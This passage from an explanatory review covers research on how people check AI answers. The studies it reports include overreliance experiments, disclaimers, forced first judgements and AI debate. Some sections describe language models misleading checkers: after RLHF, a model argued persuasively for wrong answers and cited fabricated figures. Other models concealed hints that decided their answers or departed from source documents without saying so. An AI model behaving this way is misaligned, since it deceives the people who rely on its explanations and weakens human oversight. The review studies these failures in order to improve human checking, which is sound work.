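A likely reason is that the experiments used different comparison groups. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, so the groups differed only in the explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations also saw an AI verdict, while people with only the passages did not, so some of the mistakes may have come from following the verdict rather than from the reasons given for it. At CSIRO, only the explanation group saw a text that usually supported the answer, and people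 may have taken it for a second AI's verdict.

Another factor is access to the evidence, which CSIRO's explanation group lacked. Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window, and nearly everyone looked at it. In earlier studies they cite, the sources were links to outside pages, and people clicked them only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues' explanations also referred to specific parts of the evidence, which made it easier to compare the two. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

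Access to the source passages alone is probably not enough to protect people from wrong explanations, which still seemed to mislead participants in Si and colleagues' experiment who had both. But those participants had ten paragraphs to read for each claim, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants had two texts. Warren and colleagues suspect that people would be less alert to misused evidence in longer or more complex documents. The time account may explain why, since a longer source takes more time to consult.

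The choice of answers may also have mattered. Someone who felt unsure could pick "Do more research" without deciding that the AI was wrong, while people in the other two experiments had to choose true or false, or a tick or a cross. The extra option probably reduced the use of wrong verdicts in all three groups, which would leave less room for an explanation to increase it. But people also chose more research for about a quarter of the verdicts that were right. At work, somebody would then have to do that research, and the experiment didn't measure the time that would take.

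## What do people do when the explanation is wrong?

When an explanation argues for a wrong answer, most people accept the answer and tend to be more confident in it than they would be without an explanation. The fullest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which reports a study of 16 people using ChatGPT, followed by an experiment with 308 people.

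### Sixteen people thinking aloud

The 16 people joined video calls in June 2024 and thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in maths. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first response was right for 34 of the 48 questions, and people agreed with it on 33 of those. It was wrong for 13, and people agreed with it on nine of those. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of seven when they agreed with a wrong answer and 5.97 when they agreed with a right one, so their confidence did not indicate when they had accepted a mistake.

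They then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer or given more information.

Participants judged ChatGPT largely by how well it explained itself. One called an explanation good enough to hand in as homework, but rejected another answer because ChatGPT had been inconsistent. Over both rounds, participants got 11 questions right after ChatGPT had given them a wrong answer, and in seven of these cases they had checked a source. Kim and colleagues considered these numbers too small for firm conclusions and used them to choose what to test next.

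### An invented model called Theta

In the experiment, 308 American adults from Prolific answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both, and every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each format.

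| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Time when Theta was right | 63 s | 65 s | 74 s | 78 s |
| Time when Theta was wrong | 53 s | 63 s | 83 s | 86 s |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely. People who know something about the subject would probably do better.

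When Theta gave no sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points, and the odds of agreeing with Theta were about 1.8 times as high. Explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about five points without sources and nine points with them. The five-point rise alone could be chance, but a rough calculation suggests that the average rise of about seven points probably isn't. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally good, at 5.5 out of seven. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

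Sources alone worked better, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten points. Adding an explanation undid most of this benefit, and people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as they did with no help.

Explanations had no reliable effect on time. Sources added about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because people who noticed a conflict needed time to resolve it. People opened a source only 26% of the time when one was available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When people opened a source, they took about twice as long and rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. They chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who clicks. Even after opening a source, people accepted most of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

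*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several types of data, found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why a wrong answer can come with a good argument

Theta's explanations were persuasive partly because of how the researchers obtained them. They asked ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was, much as the CSIRO researchers had done. According to Kim and colleagues, the explanations were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question. In ordinary use, a chatbot usually gives an answer and then supporting details, so a wrong answer tends to come with a justification even if the user didn't ask for one.

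Training can make the defence more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people giving feedback can't spot an error, a persuasive wrong answer scores as highly as a right one.

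*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what this does to people who check answers against a document. A small model, Llama 2 7B, answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, got the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

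The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF, using two reward models for the training. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses.

| Wrong answers that readers accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
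| General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely improved. Readers' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in one case and from 53% to 30% in the other, although they used the full three minutes before and after. In a similar experiment with computer programs and a ten-minute limit, acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to fault. In one, the model started by defending option A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and backed by more convincing evidence, some of it invented. In an argument about open-access journals, the model cited figures for economic gains in Britain and Australia, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The reader agreed with the answer because of these figures.

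### Doubts about the training result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code behind this result. The training program had cut each passage to about 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training under these conditions can teach a model to be persuasive but can hardly teach it to be correct.

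Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy stayed flat or fell. When they kept the newer setup but left out part of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern.

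The critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that shortened texts are common in training software and that companies with less computing power may have the same problem. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

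That is a fair description of many human checkers, but the original paper did not mention this choice and presented the setup as standard practice. The critique therefore leaves little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size. It affects the human results less because, however the model came to write its arguments, readers who had the passage, three minutes and a reason to be careful still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were good. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

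*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers other evidence of that incentive. After RLHF, evaluators gave a perfect rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. In a test about products for sale, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These figures measure misleading language, though, and don't show how many more errors a checker would miss.

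### Reasons that never reach the page

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out what produced the answer. Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' first study believed, at least to some extent, that ChatGPT's explanations described how it had reached its answers. Some believed this because the explanations listed sources, and others because the steps seemed easy to follow.

To test this belief, researchers add a hint to the question that suggests an answer, then check whether the model mentions the hint. In results that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews, models usually chose the suggested answer, though they would often have chosen differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the other cases, their reasoning traces gave other grounds for the answer.

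Some newer models mention the hint in the trace but leave it out of the answer users read. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model in the CSIRO experiment, acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A checker who sees only the answer gets an argument that omits the deciding fact. If someone's request contained a wrong figure for the grouse and the model copied it, the explanation might wrongly cite the article as the source.

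A model may also disregard the source document itself. In a test in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) with "opposing sources", 65% of a Claude model's traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its trace typically covered the document's structure and didn't mention the departure. A checker who read Claude's traces and knew that the task was to report the source's content would at least have a warning.

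### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

A clearer layout might help people who struggle to find mistakes in reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering problems in all six formats. The researchers kept 27 problems for which every format led to the right answer, then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions.

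Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats. A false alarm means they reported an error in a correct solution.

| Format | What people saw | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No worked reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Chain of thought | One series of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | Steps leading to the most common of several answers, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
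| Plan first | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems | Smaller problems, solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | A general method, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people located only 57% of the errors in it. They did best with the plain series of steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them check. The subproblem format only partly fits that conclusion, because people most often named it the best for locating errors and did locate 90% of them, though they also raised the most false alarms with it.

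The exact ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Each format received about 50 verdicts, split between correct and altered solutions, so a few verdicts could account for the gap in false alarms. In the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the location rates don't all come from the same problems. The prompts produced solutions that differed in length and wording as well as layout.

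### What gives a wrong explanation away

Contradictions are the clearest sign of an error, and some of Theta's explanations contained them by accident. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another listed skin as containing a higher percentage of water than lungs, but then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

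People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So a contradiction helped, but people still accepted most of the answers that the explanations had disproved. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Contradictions were also the most common clue in the experiment with claims from FoolMeTwice. But training made Wen and colleagues' model argue more consistently without making its answers much more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest having a program highlight inconsistencies so that people don't have to find them unaided.

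A mismatch with the source document is harder to remove, because better writing can't change the document. In the Theta experiment, 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. In the think-aloud study, ChatGPT used the wrong board size to answer a question about rice on a Go board. A participant accepted the answer at first, but saw the mistake after checking the sources. People have to open the source to notice a mismatch, and most people in the Theta experiment never did.

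Prior knowledge also helps, as with the journalists who rarely followed a wrong rating, but it can also lead people to reject correct answers, as in the case of the visit to Alcatraz. It may not help when the answer is correct but the explanation is flawed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which most people given such an explanation tried to make sense of it instead of doubting the AI's judgement. That doesn't harm the verdict, but it suggests that people can notice something odd in an explanation and reason it away.

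### How people who over-rely behave

A person's final verdict shows whether they missed an error, but not how they missed it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people from two universities as they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The tasks were solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's responses and measured overreliance by how much of it influenced people's final work.

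A program grouped similar sequences of clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. People who relied less on the false information read the task carefully at the start, worked more independently after checking the chatbot's response, and often edited the text they pasted. People who relied on it more tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and return to the chatbot repeatedly.

Some of the people who over-relied on the chatbot doubted a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it. Similarly, in the think-aloud study, follow-up questions changed few answers and often raised confidence. Asking the same model again can feel like checking, but it adds no independent evidence.

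Software could use these signs to warn people while they are still working, as Liu and colleagues hope. But the measure itself partly creates the link between copying and overreliance, since anyone who pastes a whole response also pastes its errors. The setting also encouraged reliance, because the time limit was short enough that people needed the chatbot and the instructions told them to use it. A checker who copies a correct paragraph to save time would show some of the same signs without having missed any errors.

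### Can explanations expose bad reasoning?

Some researchers reasonably expected explanations to reduce overreliance, because an argument may include a visibly wrong step, while a bare answer gives a checker nothing to examine. The self-contradicting explanations in the Theta experiment support this view, as does the format study, where people located 95.5% of the planted mistakes in a plain series of steps. *AI Knows Best?* also cites a finding that causal explanations help people recognise that an AI is unreliable when it is wrong.

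The most direct argument about documents comes from Warren and colleagues, who found that their explanations, which were tied to specific pieces of evidence, did not increase overreliance. They suggest that such explanations make faulty arguments easier to spot than a general summary would, but they did not show that the explanations help people catch errors.

The results conflict less if we consider where the mistake was. The people who found planted mistakes in GPT-5's solutions knew there was one to find, and it was in one of the steps in front of them. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study were also trying to judge correctness, but the mistakes were often in how the argument used a long passage that they had no time to read. A checker can find the first kind of mistake from the explanation alone, but has to go back to the source to find the second.

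Warren and colleagues warn that someone could use explanations like theirs to mislead people by choosing evidence selectively or quoting it out of context. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment did this without anyone asking it to. It supported some of its wrong answers with fragments of the real passage, and even readers who tried to check these had difficulty.

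## Do arguments on both sides, warnings or a forced first judgement help?

A one-sided explanation gives a checker no reason to doubt a wrong answer. Researchers have therefore tried adding the case against the answer, warning people that it may be wrong, or making people give their own answer before they see it. These aids usually lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but several also lead people to reject more right ones. Few experiments have tested these aids on people who had the source document open.

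### Arguments for and against an exam answer

In the entrance-exam experiment, Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting an AI's answer. People had no source to consult, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct verdict.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
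|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The paper's own tables disagree slightly. One puts the trace group's accuracy at 60.4% and its acceptance of right answers at 76%.)

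Palod and colleagues claim more than their data support. They conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the one-sided explanations and traces merely persuaded people.

Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 verdicts. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, is 37% to 57% for wrong answers accepted with a two-sided explanation and 48% to 67% with a one-sided one. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, the two-sided group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect. But this analysis compared the two-sided group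 with the others twelve times, and the paper mentions no correction for that. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the estimated gain in accuracy over the answer alone ranges from −2.6 to +17 percentage points.

The two-sided explanation did not differ reliably from the reasoning trace on any measure of people's verdicts. Applying the sensitivity formula from signal detection theory to the paper's table gives about 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.57 for the trace, compared with 0.44 for the one-sided explanation, 0.39 for the summary and 0.16 for the answer alone. By that measure, people with a two-sided explanation told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with a trace, but were less ready to accept answers. The paper states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over the answer alone, but its table shows the highest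 false trust in the group that saw only the answer.

The comparison between one-sided and two-sided explanations is more reliable. The same model wrote both, so the main difference was the added case against the answer. The contrastive explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment also shifted people's verdicts in the same direction. One weakness is that the model had to write objections to every answer, including the right ones. For an integral that the AI had evaluated correctly, the case against the answer listed possible slips, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader would need to be able to do the calculation to tell such an objection from a real one.

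Participants also said, before they saw the AI's answer, whether they knew how to solve the problem. Their accuracy depended heavily on this:

| What people saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
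| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with a two-sided one, possibly because the objections made them doubt a correct answer. Only people who thought they might solve the problem did best with the two-sided explanation. Someone checking a table against an open article is probably most like these people, since they don't know the answer yet but could find it. The paper doesn't say how many verdicts each figure is based on, but some of the numbers must be small, since each group of about 200 was split three ways.

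People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They most often found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83%), although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the actual trace helpful least often (56.5%). When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they called it unhelpful. But they gave this rating after their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

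### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

A warning is much cheaper to produce than a second argument. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one along with two other changes to an AI's advice. Each of 400 people recruited through Prolific answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong. There were four versions of the advice, and each person saw only one:

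- **Plain advice.** An answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer.** The same text, ending with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context.
- **Highlighted uncertainty.** The same text, with words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%.
- **Withheld answer.** An argument that pointed to an answer without stating it. In the jar task, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation.

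Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did the person have to choose between them. These are the results for the LSAT questions:

| Version | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% |

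People followed bad advice less often with all three changes, although the drop with the disclaimer was borderline (p = 0.05). With highlights or a withheld answer, they also seemed to follow good advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer reliably raised the ratio of good to bad advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62.

Surprisingly, the disclaimer did best, even though it was the same sentence every time and didn't indicate which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, and a careful reader can find the error in a logic problem. But the finding rests on two LSAT questions and a p-value of 0.04, and it didn't recur in the jar task. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message every day may learn to ignore it.

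In the jar task, they measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400, sees the advice 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If we count any weight above 0.5 as following the advice, people with plain advice followed 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad. When people had to do the last calculation themselves, they followed 45% of each, so they no longer favoured the good advice. Many apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth the arithmetic. The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the drop from 80% to 45%, which looks like a misprint for such a large difference.

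People who spend longer on AI advice aren't necessarily checking it. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. This ratio was about the same with the disclaimer as with plain advice. Highlights raised it significantly, and withholding the answer raised it most, nearly doubling it in the jar task. But the people who took longest did not make the best use of the advice, and they probably spent much of that time working out what the advice was.

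None of the changes brought people close to the best possible result. On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after people saw the AI's advice, but it would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Their confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

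Everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show whether answering first helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a forced first answer as one of three forms of "cognitive forcing". The term comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's quick judgement and prompt more careful thought.

The experiment included 199 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and explained its choice with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. It was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. The forcing designs delayed them:

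- **Decide first.** People made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait.** The suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask.** The suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people in the ordinary designs picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. With forcing, this fell to 48%, and correct picks rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI picked correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

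Forcing made little difference over all the questions, with people finding the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% with the ordinary designs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the gain on those alone should have raised the total by about five points. But a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait.

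People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of five). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be chance. Across the designs, people who reported more trust in the AI's suggestions tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also gave people a short questionnaire on how much they enjoy demanding mental work. With the forcing designs, acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more, and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not significant. The people who gained most also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so a company that relied on user ratings might drop the design that was helping them.

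The paper doesn't report how long each decision took. The session of 26 questions and two questionnaires took 15 minutes on average, or less than 35 seconds per question, so a compulsory 30-second wait adds a lot of time.

In document checking, deciding first would mean finding the location of the grouse study in the article before seeing that the model had written "Alberta, Canada". The checker's judgement would be independent, but they would be filling in the table by hand, so the model would save no time. A quicker version would show the model's answer but hide its explanation until the checker had looked at the source and given a verdict. The explanation could then serve as a second opinion, mainly when it disagreed with the verdict. Spillner and colleagues' participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them, so this step might add little time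 when the two agree. None of these experiments tested this approach on documents.

### Two AI systems arguing about a text

Unlike a two-sided explanation, a debate includes replies to objections. Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge, and each can point out flaws in the other's argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than lying convincingly.

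Several experiments simulate that gap in knowledge by not letting the judge read the full text. Usually, two debaters read a story and are given a question about it with two possible answers. Each debater defends a different answer, and the judge picks one after reading only their arguments.

In early experiments, arguments for the possible answers did not help people answer questions about a passage. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), everyone could read the passage for a limited time, and some people also got arguments and counter-arguments. They did slightly worse than people who had only the passage when there was little to gain from abstaining, and no better when the rewards encouraged them to abstain unless they were very confident. A single round of arguments had not helped in an earlier experiment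 either.

Later experiments that hid the text completely had better results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with a debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that might be wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debates between strong models helped both people and weaker models, and the results improved when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. For comparison, that study also gave a "naive" judge only the question and the two answers, and an "expert" judge the whole story.

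The later results may look better because of the contrast with the naive judge, who has no text and so learns something new from almost any accurate quotation. People who have already read part of the passage need less from the debate, and the arguments take up time and attention. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps AI judges most when it supplies information they lack. They also cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which models judging debates with no hidden text did not consistently do better than when they answered the question directly.

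*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also hid the story, but used a language model as the judge. As debaters got better at winning, their debates became slightly but significantly more useful for finding the right answer. A single model arguing for an assigned answer was less useful. The paper gives three reasons: the judge doesn't know how strong the other side's case is, can't compare the two arguments directly, and is easier to exploit when no opponent can object. These reasons apply equally to a person reading a one-sided explanation.

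Carro and colleagues ran the newest experiment with human judges, which used no hidden text. They recruited 507 people through Prolific and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments. For each question, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One question was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

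| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for an assigned statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the discussion |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the discussion |

Only the 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the others. Two other groups that read a debate before discussing the question gained 11 and 4 points, so the typical gain is probably smaller than 16 points. The debate group's final accuracy was nine points higher than that of the group that read a single AI's argument. With about 100 people per group, a rough calculation suggests that this gap could be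 due to chance.

People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right when they had read a debate than in the experiments with one-sided explanations. Debate readers were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only about 28% of verdicts were that confident. A team could accept those verdicts and look up the rest, although a quarter of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence gave 65% accuracy, but each answer took several people's time.

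The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. AI judges improved much less consistently. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results from AI judges are therefore weak evidence of how a debate would affect a person's judgement.

### How much the aids add to a check

For someone with many answers to check, the main burden of an aid is the time spent reading it or waiting for it. Most of these experiments didn't report that time, so where it's missing, the table gives the length of the text or the delay.

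| Aid | What it adds | What people could check against |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided exam explanation | Up to 500 words, compared with up to 250 for a one-sided one | Nothing |
| Disclaimer | One sentence, with little change in time | The question or photograph, but no outside sources |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Significantly more time | The same |
| Withheld answer | The most time, nearly double in the jar task | The same |
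| Forced first judgement | A full decision before the AI's suggestion | A photograph of the meal |
| Forced wait | 30 seconds | A photograph of the meal |
| Debate about a story | More text to read, time not known | Part of the passage for a limited time, or nothing |
| Debate about scientific facts | Up to 600 words | Nothing |

None of these tests let people freely consult a complete document. Warren and colleagues' test of uncertainty explanations came closest, because the evidence was one click away. The explanations had no reliable effect on how often people used wrong verdicts.

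A long explanation or debate can save time only if the source is long enough. At 240 words a minute, a two-sided explanation of 500 words takes about two minutes to read. People with the whole article in the CSIRO experiment needed only 46 seconds per cell, so for a short news story it would be quicker to search the article instead. Debate looks better for long texts, because a passage of 5,000 tokens, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, while a 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes. A judge who reads only the debate would save most of that time, but in the group with the significant gain, people who relied on a debate still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time.

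## When is a faster check worth the errors it lets through?

A faster check saves time, but each missed error or needless rejection takes someone time to deal with later. If we count all of these in minutes, we can see which kind of help takes the least time in total. The CSIRO experiment by Irons and colleagues provides enough figures to try this. The totals below are calculated from its published averages, including the detection rates derived from them earlier.

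### A price for each kind of mistake

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong. Let *M* be the number of minutes a missed error costs, over and above what it would have cost to correct it straight away. Let *R* be the number of minutes someone loses by redoing a right answer that the checker rejected. Then

total cost = checking time + *M* × missed errors + *R* × false rejections

The table sets *R* at five minutes, an invented figure, and tries three values of *M*.

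| 1,000 answers, 300 wrong | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 12.7 h | 9.2 h | 7.1 h | 0 |
| Missed errors | 79 | 58 | 179 | 300 |
| False rejections | 64 | 111 | 14 | 0 |
| Total cost if *M* is 2 minutes | 20.7 h | 20.4 h | 14.1 h | 10.0 h |
| Total cost if *M* is 10 minutes | 31.2 h | 28.1 h | 37.9 h | 50.0 h |
| Total cost if *M* is 1 hour | 97 h | 76 h | 187 h | 300 h |

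If a missed error wastes less than about four minutes, not checking at all takes the least time overall. Above about five minutes, checking with passages takes the least. Written explanations are the fastest option only between those two points, because anyone who cares enough about errors to spend time checking will usually want a check that catches more than 40% of them.

The ranking also depends on *R*, the time a false rejection loses. If that is 20 minutes, explanations take the least total time when a missed error loses between 6 and 14 minutes, the whole article when it loses between 14 and 35, and passages when it loses more than 35. The whole article can take the least total time only if a false rejection loses at least eight minutes.

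Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting the price at which such a decision flips, and calls it the break-even defect cost:

break-even cost = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

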